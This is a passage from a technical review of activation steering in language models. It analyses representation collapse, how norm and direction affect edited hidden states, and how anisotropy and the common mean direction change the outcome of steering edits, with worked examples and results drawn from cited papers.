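| 3 | 69% | 31% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of about 1.7, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak before those inside it. They infer that there is a "sweet spot", a range of strengths at which the concept's tokens are likely but the probability is not yet concentrated on a few of them.

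This rise and fall can occur without hidden states merging. In the simplified model, the difference between two prompts' logits is W(x − y) at every strength, because nothing normalizes the states. The prompt loses its influence only because the gaps between token logits grow until they outweigh that constant difference. In a real transformer, these gaps are bounded and the difference between prompts shrinks. Both processes can lead to similar text, in which words for the target concept appear whatever the user wrote, but only the shrinking difference between prompts is representation collapse.

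The simplified model and a transformer also have different limits as the added vector grows. The simplified model ends up with all its probability on the tokens with the highest log-odds. If several tokens tie, they share it in proportion to their original probabilities, so the output can still depend on the prompt. A transformer's logits settle at finite values, which can leave the probability spread over many tokens.

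### Cross-entropy: a curve, then a plateau

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering raises it by about

½ α² × (variance of M over the tokens that the model predicts, averaged over contexts)

The increase in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero. A small steering strength therefore raises the cross-entropy very little, and doubling that strength roughly quadruples the increase. In the three-token example, the variance is 0.41, so a strength of 0.1 adds about 0.002 to the cross-entropy and a strength of 0.2 adds about 0.009.

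In the simplified model, the cross-entropy eventually rises linearly with steering strength, because the logits of unlikely tokens keep falling further behind. In the three-token example, the increase reaches 9.4 at α = 5 and keeps growing by nearly 3 per unit of strength. The transformer limit instead produces a plateau, because once the output has settled on one fixed distribution, more steering does not raise the cross-entropy. The two theories therefore predict different curves at large strengths, so the shape of the measured curve is evidence about which one holds there.

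### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models: a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3 (the largest being Qwen3-8B), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They built vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, coding and medicine, and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

In early, middle and late layers, the cross-entropy curves were U-shaped around zero and flattened at large strengths in both directions. This fits the transformer limit and contradicts the simplified model's straight line. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell as the strength increased.

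Of the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, most rose in probability and then fell as α increased from zero, while a few rose throughout. At middle and late layers, these tokens were usually related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. At early layers, they were often unrelated to it.

A third test measured how often generated text expressed the concept, with Gemma 3 12B as the judge. The theory predicts an S-shaped rise, and the results followed it less reliably than in the other tests. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output degenerated. In others, the judge made errors. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge classified words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early peak. A stricter judging prompt largely removed it.

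None of these experiments compared hidden states or output distributions across prompts. The plateau is good evidence that the output stops changing as α grows, but the curve would also flatten if each prompt settled on its own distribution. The evidence that every prompt reaches the same distribution comes from the proof. The proof is sound and its assumptions fit these models, so the limit almost certainly exists. It is much less clear how large an edit must be before a given model comes close to that limit. The curves don't show this, because they use the raw strength α instead of the relative size ρ.

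### Moderate strengths

The limit depends on αv being much longer than h + R(α), and R(α) can be large. Suppose a state has norm 100 at the point of the edit, and the later layers together add a vector of length 500. An edit with ρ = 3 has length 300. It raises the cosine between the ten example states to 0.9, but this edit is still shorter than the vector the later layers add. If those layers respond strongly to the remaining differences between the states, different prompts can still lead to quite different outputs.

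Much practical steering is weaker than that. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) follows earlier work in setting its edits to about 15% of the state's norm, and reports no catastrophic collapse across a threefold range of strengths. In the ten-state example, that size of edit (ρ = 0.15) leaves 98% of the original 1 − cos. The sweep in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* stops at ρ = 1, which leaves half in the same example.

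Steered models can nevertheless seem to ignore the user's prompt at ordinary strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that they often stopped following the prompt and produced only the steered behaviour. Their coherence score was 49.3, against about 88 for models instructed to show the same behaviour. Merged hidden states, as in the large-vector limit, could explain this, but the steering vector may instead outweigh the prompt in the logits, as in the simplified model, or the edited states may be unlike any the later layers were trained on. The generated text alone can't distinguish these explanations.

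### Edits to only some positions

Taimeskhanov and colleagues state their limit for an edit at every position, but the proof works for each position separately. Wherever αv is part of the residual stream, it dominates that position's final state as α grows. Editing only the last position is therefore enough to make the next token independent of the prompt in the limit. They also tested last-position edits at every layer of Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3-8B, and token probabilities again rose and fell.

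Hidden states at positions without the added vector do not become alike in this way. Each position's residual stream still contains its own token's embedding, and the edit can affect it only through attention, whose output is bounded. If the vector is added to the prompt positions but not the reply, the prompt states become nearly identical after the edited layer, so attention can retrieve little about the prompt from them. In the layers before the edit, however, each new token can still attend to the original prompt states, and its residual stream can carry that information past the edited layer. The reply can therefore still depend on the prompt at any steering strength, and a later edit leaves more unedited layers to supply that information.

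## Separating the effect of norm from the effect of direction

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both its direction and its length. Suppose the state and the added vector each have length 100. If they are at right angles, the result has length 141 and a cosine of 0.71 with the added vector. If their cosine is 0.3 before the addition, the result has length 161 and a cosine of 0.81, and if it is −0.3, the result has length 118 and a cosine of 0.59. The same α therefore changes direction and length by different amounts for different tokens, and a sweep over α can't show which change causes the damage.

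The collapse derived above comes from hidden states converging in direction, and normalization removes differences in their length. Some researchers nonetheless suspect that the change in length causes collapse. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) gives representation collapse as a reason to worry about adding vectors to hidden states, and proposes rotating the states at constant length instead.

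### Splitting a state into length and angle

Aparin and Gaintseva describe each hidden state h by its length r and its cosine c with a concept direction s, where s has length 1:

r = ‖h‖, c = (h·s) / r

h = r (c s + √(1 − c²) q)

The unit vector q points along the rest of the state, the part at right angles to s. That part holds whatever the state encodes about the context besides the concept. They compare six edits, all of which leave q alone and change only r and c:

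| Edit | New state | Keeps the length? | Same final cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αs | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | r (h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with a separate α for each token | No | Yes, γ |
| Rotation to a target | r (γs + √(1 − γ²) q) | Yes | Yes, γ |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | r (cos θ′ s + sin θ′ q), with θ′ = max(θ − Δθ, 0) | Yes | No |
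| Scaled rotation | βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) q) | Only if β = 1 | Yes, γ |

Here γ is the target cosine and θ is the state's original angle to s. Matched addition reaches the target with

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Matched addition and rotation to a target produce hidden states with exactly the same direction, so any difference in their effects must come from the norm. The same is true of addition with and without rescaling. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes COAST, a method that also keeps the norm and sets the cosine to a target value.

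The seven models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and Gemma 2 9B, plus the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Aparin and Gaintseva edited every token position at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model. They took concept directions from TruthfulQA (truthfulness), SST-2 and IMDB (sentiment), and CivilComments (toxicity), computing each direction as a difference of means over 256 pairs of completions.

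They set γ to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For the edits that use one strength for all tokens, they searched for the α or Δθ that gave the same cosine on average. This makes the edits comparable on average, but the cosine for an individual token can still be far from that average.

### What the norm carries

The probes described earlier detected almost no information in the norm about the concepts. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling states to norm 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and probes given only the norm never scored above 57.9%, where chance is about 50%. This held even for Gemma, whose norms vary much more than those of the other models. You et al. similarly found that the average norms for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct.

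Probes can detect information in a hidden state that the model's later computation doesn't depend on. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved hidden states a fixed distance, either by changing only their length or by turning them in a random direction. They did this at every position in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small model that uses LayerNorm. The states typically had norms of 15 to 25. A displacement of 1 raised the cross-entropy by 0.368 when it changed their direction and by 0.009 when it changed their length. Subject–verb agreement was more sensitive to length. At a displacement of 5, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1% when the length changed and to 87.9% when the direction changed.

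In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, changing the length of hidden states damaged cross-entropy about five times more than changing their direction by a displacement of the same size. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is the cause, but RMSNorm discards length just as LayerNorm does. A simpler possible cause is that some states were almost deleted. They compared models at the same absolute displacement, which is a larger ρ where states are shorter, and half of their length changes were reductions, so a short state could lose nearly its whole length.

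### Same direction, different length

Scaled rotation isolates the effect of length most cleanly, because changing β does not change the direction of the edited state. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, on 200 Wikipedia passages and divided it by the unedited model's perplexity. The task score is the average change, in percentage points, on the four concept datasets.

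| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task score, β = 1 | Task score, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target cosine of 0.7, making the hidden state 20% longer lowers perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changes the task score. Making it 10% shorter raises the perplexity ratio to 262.5. So length affects perplexity, and preserving it exactly is not the best choice for a strong edit.

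But both models in the last row are badly damaged. If the unedited perplexity were 10, the edits would raise it to about 1,500 and 840. Cross-entropy rises by roughly 5.0 and 4.4, so the extra length removes only about an eighth of the damage. Even the task score is lower at 0.7 than at 0.5.

A state of length 100 at right angles to the concept direction s can reach a cosine of 0.7 with s by rotation or by addition. Rotation gives it a component of 70 along s and shrinks its context component, along q, from 100 to √(100² − 70²), or about 71. Addition adds 98 along s and leaves the context component at 100, so the state becomes 1.4 times as long. Scaled rotation with β = 1.2 lies in between, with 84 along s and 86 along q.

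Rotation and addition differ negligibly for small edits. At γ = 0.3, rotation keeps 95% of the context component, and matched addition lengthens the state by only 5%. This fits Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that the two edits performed alike at low targets, while at high targets matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and better MMLU scores.

### Capacity or later updates

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that the norm partly determines a state's "effective representational capacity". If so, adding a strong concept without increasing the norm leaves less capacity for everything else, and a larger norm leaves more. However, the next layer receives a normalized copy of the state, in which concept and context have the same proportions at every β, so the larger norm gives that layer no more information about the context.

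Length can act only through the running sum. If a later layer adds an update f to a state that an edit has lengthened by a factor β, the result is

βh + f = β (h + f/β)

The next normalization removes the β outside the bracket. The same step applies to every later layer, so multiplying a state by 1.2 is equivalent to dividing everything the later layers add at that position by 1.2 (apart from the small constant ε). The β sweep therefore varies the strength of later updates, and the 1.8-fold improvement came from weakening them by 17%.

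This favours a simpler account, in which rotation shrinks the context component while later layers add about as much as before, so their updates become larger than the context component. If those updates have a total length of 100, the context component also has length 100 in the unedited state above. Its length is 71 after rotation, 86 with β = 1.2, and 100 with addition.

The results at γ = 0.1 also fit this account slightly better. The later updates should be nearly normal and useful at this value, so weakening them should do some harm, while extra capacity should do none. Perplexity was marginally higher at β = 1.2, which gave the best result in only 10 of 70 comparisons, compared with all 70 at γ = 0.7.

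Aparin and Gaintseva also tilted q while holding the length and the concept cosine constant. A tilt of 0.1 radians raised perplexity by about 5%, and a tilt of 0.2 radians (11 degrees) raised it by about 22%. These increases show that the model's predictions depend on the context component, but both accounts already assume this dependence.

We do not yet know why weaker updates help after a strong edit. The updates may be correct but too large for the shrunken context, or they may be wrong because the layers received unusual states. One could test this by recording the unedited model's updates and adding those after the edit instead. Perplexity should fall if the edited model's updates were wrong, and stay high if they were only too large.

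### Why rescaling ordinary addition changes little

Aparin and Gaintseva found that addition and rescaled addition stayed close in both task score and perplexity. The two should differ if a state's length matters through its effect on later updates. At an average cosine of 0.7, addition makes a typical state about 1.4 times as long, so restoring its original length makes later updates about 1.4 times as strong relative to it. Matched addition and rotation to a target differ by the same factor.

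A likely reason is the treatment of states with very large norms. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's state has a far larger norm than the others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm is 7% of its mean across the last tokens of different prompts, but 479% across all prompt tokens. A fixed α hardly turns a state with such a large norm, with or without rescaling, whereas a per-token target turns it as far as any other. Since many attention heads depend on the first token, turning its state could spoil the updates at every later position, which would make the strength of the updates matter much more.

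The results for rotation by a fixed angle are consistent with this explanation. Rotation also turns the first token's hidden state, and at high strengths it produced much higher perplexity than rescaled addition, although both keep the norm. The explanation is still a conjecture, and it is less convincing for Gemma, where norms vary by about 50% even among last prompt tokens. Repeating the comparison without editing the first token would test it directly.

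*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that its measures for preserving fluency in additive steering cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of restoring the norm. The measures include both rescaling the state and limiting its component along the steering vector. The limit reduces how far the state turns, so it could account for most of the improvement.

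### The case for rotation

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out that norms grow with depth, so the right α differs from layer to layer, while an angle has the same meaning at every layer. A poor choice of α gives incoherent text. They also argue that RMSNorm makes direction the basic unit of representation, so an edit should change direction alone. They treat addition and the removal of a direction as restricted rotations. Addition always rotates through less than 180 degrees, and removal always rotates to 90 degrees from the concept.

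Their method rotates within one fixed plane. Two perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ and b₂, span the plane. The first is the concept direction, and the second comes from the main way in which that direction varies between layers. If h_P is the part of the state in the plane and φ is the target angle, the edit is

h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (cos φ b₁ + sin φ b₂)

The edit leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. Vu and Nguyen apply it after each normalization, to the copy of the hidden state that the attention or MLP layer receives. Keeping the norm has a clearer purpose there than in the residual stream, because no further normalization comes between the edit and the layer.

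Vu and Nguyen rotated the hidden states of six models within a plane, covering the full circle in steps of 10 degrees. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle. Two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, often became incoherent over a wide range of angles, even though the rotation preserved the norm. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to other features that share the plane in small models. An adaptive version, which rotates only states with a positive component along the concept direction, kept perplexity lower and steadier.

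You and colleagues object that addition changes length by an amount that depends on both the strength and the state's alignment, which they call "uncontrolled magnitude distortion". They turn each state along the shortest path towards the concept instead. With θ as the angle between them, and t running from 0 (no change) to 1 (fully aligned with s),

h′ = ‖h‖ [sin((1 − t)θ) h/‖h‖ + sin(tθ) s] / sin θ

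This version rotates each state through a fraction t of its own angle, so different tokens can end at different cosines. A gate sets t for each token and leaves a state unchanged unless it points far enough away from the concept.

The argument from normalization is weaker than it looks. If layers depend only on the hidden state's direction, the change in length from adding a vector does not affect them directly. It matters only through later updates to the hidden state, and in Aparin and Gaintseva's strong edits, a greater length helped.

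You et al. do report better open-ended answers with gated rotation. Their score is the share of answers that one judge model rates truthful multiplied by the share that another rates informative. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the score was 74.4% without steering, 68.0% with addition and 77.8% with gated rotation. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 48.2%, 49.7% and 54.6%, so addition did not lower the score there. These gains can't be attributed to the norm, because the method also uses a gate to determine which tokens it edits and by how much.

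### Whether keeping the norm prevents collapse

Rotation at constant length can collapse hidden states completely. If two states start at right angles to s and an edit brings both to a cosine of γ with it, the new cosine between them satisfies

1 − cos_new = (1 − γ²) (1 − cos_old)

The norm doesn't appear in this equation. At γ = 0.7, 51% of the original difference remains, whether the edit rotates the states or adds a vector. As γ approaches 1, the difference vanishes in both cases, but rotation gets there with a much smaller edit:

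| Share of 1 − cos that remains | ρ for addition | ρ for rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.17 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.34 |
| 0% | Not at any finite ρ | 1.41 |

In the formula from You et al., every rotated state points exactly along s when t = 1. If the edit covers all positions, only the states' lengths can carry information about the prompt past that layer.

The equation also implies that representation collapse probably does not cause most of the 150-fold rise in perplexity at γ = 0.7, because about half of the original difference between states remains when they leave the edited layer. Other causes could include the change in the first token's direction, or later layers receiving states unlike any they received in training.

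You et al. measured collapse as the fall in effective rank of the token states at layer 14 of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran both rotation and addition at ten strengths and switched the gate off for rotation. (Their stated threshold of 0.999 would switch off nearly all steering instead, so it is probably missing a minus sign.) Effective rank fell under both methods. They claim that rotation is more "collapse-efficient" because it gave better answers at the same fall in rank. That may be true, but the two methods also differ in how much they turn each token's state. The test did not include rescaled addition, which would have separated this difference from the effect of length.

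Strong rotation also made answers much less informative. For the base LLaMA-3.1-8B, the judge rated 96% of answers informative without steering and 12% at the highest strength, while the share rated truthful rose from 38% to 97%. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, and a model that gave this reply to nearly every question would also score high on truthfulness and low on informativeness. Either collapse or a stronger tendency to decline to answer could produce this pattern.

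Angular Steering limits collapse because it changes only the part of the state in its rotation plane. If a tenth of each state's length lies in that plane, ρ can't exceed 0.2 in any one application, and the cosine between two states of equal length can rise by at most 0.02. This benefit comes mostly from the edit being small, since an added vector with ρ = 0.2 would also leave 96% of the original 1 − cos in the ten-state example.

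## How anisotropy changes the outcome of an edit

Real hidden states start out pointing in much more similar directions than the ten example states that illustrated collapse, which started at right angles to one another. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) averaged the cosines of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at each layer of 21 models. The average was between 0.86 and 0.99 in the layers where a model's representations of different languages overlapped most.

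This crowding, or anisotropy, combines two patterns. All states can share an offset from the origin, so each points roughly along their average, the common mean direction. Their variation around that average can also lie mostly in a few directions. The table shows both patterns for four of the models, along with a transfer score, the average accuracy in other languages after fine-tuning on English.

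| Model | Mean cosine | Directions that hold 98% of the variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.67 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.41 |

The hidden states of OPT-6.7B are almost parallel, but describing their variation around the mean takes thousands of directions. Qwen3-8B's states are just as parallel but vary mostly within a plane. A few very long states could be enough to produce that plane, since variance depends on squared length. Adding a fixed vector to every state moves the mean and leaves the variation around it unchanged, so the mean's offset from the origin matters more for steering than that variation does.

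Directions with little variance can still carry important information. In the layers where two directions held 98% of the variance, Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a state came from. Classifiers given only those two directions did no better than chance, while those given only the remaining 2% of the variance were right 96–99% of the time. When an edit lengthens the states and normalization shrinks them again, differences this small are the first to become negligible.

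### Why hidden states share a direction

The oldest explanation of anisotropy concerns rare words. The output matrix contains one vector per token. After each training example, gradient descent moves the correct token's vector towards the current hidden state and every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that other token. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all of its updates push it away, and rare tokens drift together. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) attributes this account to Gao, Biś and their colleagues. Biś's group found that subtracting the average vector made the representations almost isotropic.

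Plain gradient descent can't shift the average of the vocabulary's vectors, though. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Ignoring the learning rate, their vectors move by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 times the hidden state. These sum to zero, so the average vector doesn't move. But the usual optimizer, Adam, divides each update by an estimate of its typical size, the square root of the second moment. In the extreme case where this makes all three updates equally long, they become +1, −1 and −1, and the average moves away from the hidden state. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies the second moment as a cause of anisotropic embeddings and proposes a modified optimizer. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that the shift originates in the output embeddings, not the input embeddings.

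This explains the token vectors better than it explains the hidden states. A component shared by all output embeddings adds the same amount to every token's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it has no direct effect on how the hidden states are trained. It can enter the residual stream if the model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 do this, but Qwen3-32B does not.

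Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention itself produces anisotropy. They measured it in models that take characters or bytes as input, which should have no rare-word problem, and found high cosine similarities in at least one layer of every model. Every layer of the speech models they tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most convolutional networks, which generally do not use attention, were close to isotropic.

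Godey and colleagues also added a random vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block and gradually increased its length. At every length, the outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were, and attention became sharper, with more weight on a few tokens. Attention weights depend on dot products between queries and keys, two sets of vectors that each layer computes from the hidden states. Across training checkpoints of BERT, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions. This made the dot products larger and the attention sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the common direction is a by-product.

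The speech results are good evidence that word frequency isn't the only cause of anisotropy. The byte-level results are weaker evidence, because bytes also differ greatly in frequency. Calling anisotropy "inherent" seems too strong, since MiT, a vision transformer, was nearly isotropic.

Bernas and colleagues found that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. The correlation was much weaker in one EuroBERT model and slightly positive in another. They also found that gradients were unusually large along the main directions in which activations already varied, so training may reinforce an unevenness that has another origin.

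These causes can operate together. Training a model with Coupled Adam and measuring the hidden states in its middle layers would help separate them. If those states were still nearly parallel, the shift in the embeddings could not be the main cause.

### Whether anisotropy does harm

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect because it gives unrelated texts a high cosine similarity, which distorts cosine-based search. Forcing representations apart has mostly not helped. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, BART and other models with three methods designed to increase isotropy. Most scores stayed about the same or fell. The method that increased isotropy the most, a penalty on uneven singular values in the output matrix, lowered a multilingual BART's English–Romanian translation score from 26.2 to about 22.9 BLEU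 (a measure of overlap with reference translations) and its German–English score from 22.8 to about 16.3. The penalty may also harm performance in ways unrelated to isotropy, so these results don't prove that isotropy is bad.

A high cosine is also a poor indicator of a model's quality. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both average 0.99, but Qwen3-8B has the highest transfer score in the table above and OPT-6.7B has the lowest, probably because its training data is mostly English. However, *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* reports that reducing anisotropy during training improves performance on large enough datasets. The two findings are compatible, since preventing a shift from the start is different from removing one from a trained model.

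### One long state or many aligned states

The first token's massive activation can also make a whole set of hidden states look compressed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced this activation to one layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's state has an ordinary length until layer 7. There, its large entries coincide with large learned gains in RMSNorm, so the MLP receives a longer vector for this token than for the others. The MLP amplifies that vector until it is hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of the other tokens. The residual stream carries this output forward, and the direction of this output stays almost the same across inputs and later layers.

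This rigidity may slightly reduce performance. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the entries with the largest gains in the input to attention, from that layer onwards, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points higher on five benchmarks without further training.

The lower bound on σ₁² from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues covers both a long state and alignment among states. Let L be the long state's length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states. Let A be the others' alignment with it, meaning the average squared cosine, weighted by squared length. Then

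σ₁² ≥ L² + A·R

p₁ ≥ (L² + A·R) / (L² + R)

The first line follows from the definition of σ₁², because the line's right-hand side is the sum of all the states' squared components along the long state. The top share p₁ is therefore close to 1 if L² is much larger than R, or if A is close to 1.

Two sets of 101 states illustrate the difference. In the first set, all the states are at right angles to one another, but one is very long. In the second, all have the same length and nearly the same direction.

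| | One long state | Many aligned states |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first state | 1,000 | 10 |
| Length of each of the other 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Cosine of the others with the first | 0 | 0.99 |
| Top share p₁ | 0.99 | At least 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.15 bits | At most 0.27 bits |
| Top share after scaling every state to length 1 | 0.01 | At least 0.98 |

Only the second set resembles representation collapse, although both look severely compressed by the raw measures. RMSNorm scales every state to a fixed size before each layer, much as in the last row, so the layers receive 101 quite different directions from the first set and 101 nearly identical ones from the second.

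An edit can even lower the raw measure while making the states more similar. For example, if an edit adds the same vector of length 30 to every state in the first set, and that vector is at right angles to all of them, the cosine between any two of the 100 ordinary states rises from 0 to 0.9. The top share still falls from 0.99 to 0.91, because the ordinary states are now longer and make up more of the total squared length.

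Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the massive activation in Llama 3 8B causes compression. They set the first MLP's contribution to the first token to zero, which kept that token's state within about twice the length of the others. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, where massive activations form in several stages, blocking one stage removed part of the compression and blocking all of them removed it entirely. They also found that the alignment term A·R was small compared with L² in unedited models, so the extra compression comes mainly from the one long state.

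Even 0.5 bits is a low entropy. It requires a top share of at least 0.71, which the common mean direction could explain. (The paper's plots describe the entropy as normalized, and this bound would not apply if the values are fractions of a maximum.)

Strong compression of this kind is normal. It appears about 1,000 steps into training Pythia models and extends through the middle layers. Near the output, the other tokens' states grow until the first token's state is less than ten times as long as theirs, and the entropy rises again. Linear classifiers for several tasks worked best on states from the middle layers, between 25% and 75% of the model's depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps with such tasks, but the evidence is thin because the low entropy mainly reflects the first token and is a poor measure of how the other tokens' states relate to one another.

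### When an edit overlaps the common mean

Write each hidden state as h = m + e, where m is the common mean and e is the part that distinguishes this state from the others. Adding αv changes it to

h′ = (m + αv) + e

The bracketed term is the same for every state. The edit lengthens this shared term if v points partly along m, and at first shortens it if v points partly against m. The part that distinguishes states, e, doesn't change, but normalization then divides it by a different length.

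The effect has a simple formula if the states have equal lengths and their distinguishing parts are at right angles to one another, to m and to v. Let c₀ be the cosine between two states before the edit, and let ω be the cosine between v and m. The share of the original 1 − cos that survives is

1 / (1 + 2ωρ√c₀ + ρ²)

With no overlap, ω is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier 1/(1 + ρ²). The table gives the surviving share for states that start with a cosine of 0.9.

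| ρ | ω = −1 | ω = −0.5 | ω = 0 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 332% | 129% | 80% | 58% | 45% |
| 1 | 974% | 95% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 3 | 23% | 14% | 10% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Overlap strongly affects the outcome of moderate edits. Steering with +α and −α can have very different effects because reversing the vector changes the sign of ω. At ρ = 1 and an overlap of 0.5, about a third of the original difference survives when steering in one direction, and nearly all survives in the other. By ρ = 10 the overlap hardly matters, which agrees with the limit derived earlier.

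Shares above 100% mean that the states have become more distinct. A vector with ρ ≈ 0.95 pointing exactly opposite the mean would cancel m and leave only the distinguishing parts, which are at right angles to one another. A longer vector would create a new common component pointing the other way. More distinct states aren't necessarily better, because training fitted the later layers to states that contain m.

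Removing a direction has a similar effect. For a direction u of length 1, the component that the edit removes is

h·u = m·u + e·u

The term m·u is the same for every state. If m has length 95 and its cosine with u is 0.5, the edit subtracts about 47 units along u, even from a state whose distinguishing part has no component along u. If u were at right angles to m, the edit would leave that state unchanged. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that final-layer edits overlapping the common mean made half of one model's outputs degenerate, compared with about 1% once the overlap was removed.

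The way researchers compute a steering vector can give it this overlap. The simplest method averages the states from texts that show a behaviour, without subtracting anything. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* that this average contains both the behaviour's direction and the offset common to all states. They computed such averages in GPT-2 XL for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and ranked the vocabulary by dot product with each. All three genres had the same top five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average state over general training text, the top tokens included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

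The offset along the common mean can be much larger than the part that carries the behaviour. If the average has 95 units along that mean and 10 along the behaviour's direction, adding 30 units of the behaviour requires α = 3, which also adds 285 units along the mean. For two states of length 100 with a starting cosine of 0.9, this leaves only about 7% of the original cosine distance. Adding the same 30 units with a centred vector leaves about 92%.

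Jorgensen and colleagues also tested vectors intended to make GPT-J-6B perform tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy on six tasks was 45.7% with centred vectors and 29.2% without centring. Centring did not help at every layer, though. Differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it would help, so the benefit must depend on more than the size of the offset.

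Most of the offset cancels in a difference-of-means vector, but it cancels completely only if both sets of texts have the same average component along the common mean. If those components are 95 and 85, the vector keeps 10 units along the mean, which may be as large as the part that carries the behaviour.

### Weighting directions by the second moment

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use anisotropy to choose the edit itself. Their method is COAST, which keeps the norm and moves each state to a target cosine. Many possible states meet the target. With all states scaled to length 1, COAST searches for the state x that minimizes

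cost = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over ordinary states, estimated from 100,000 tokens at each edited location. The penalty for a small change along a direction is the squared length of the change times the average squared component of ordinary states along that direction. If unit-length states have a typical cosine of 0.9 with one another, their average squared component along the common mean direction is about 0.9, and all the directions orthogonal to it share the remaining 0.1. For a change of a given length, the penalty is therefore largest along the common mean direction.

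If every direction had the same weight, the smallest edit that reaches the target would be an ordinary rotation, known as Slerp. COAST starts from the Slerp result and improves it by gradient descent, moving only among states that meet the target.

The weighting could make collapse worse. A formula in the paper's proof implies that, at the exact optimum, a component with weight λ keeps a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of its size, where μ depends on the state and the target. For an edit that turns a state strongly towards the steering direction, μ is positive, so heavily weighted components keep the largest fraction of their size. The small components that distinguish one state from another shrink most.

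For example, take the states (0, 0.95, 0.32) and (0, 0.95, −0.32), whose common mean lies along the second axis. The second moment gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to the second and third axes. Steering along the first axis to a cosine of 0.7 gives:

| Method | Edited states | Share of 1 − cos that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Slerp | (0.70, 0.68, ±0.23) | 51% |
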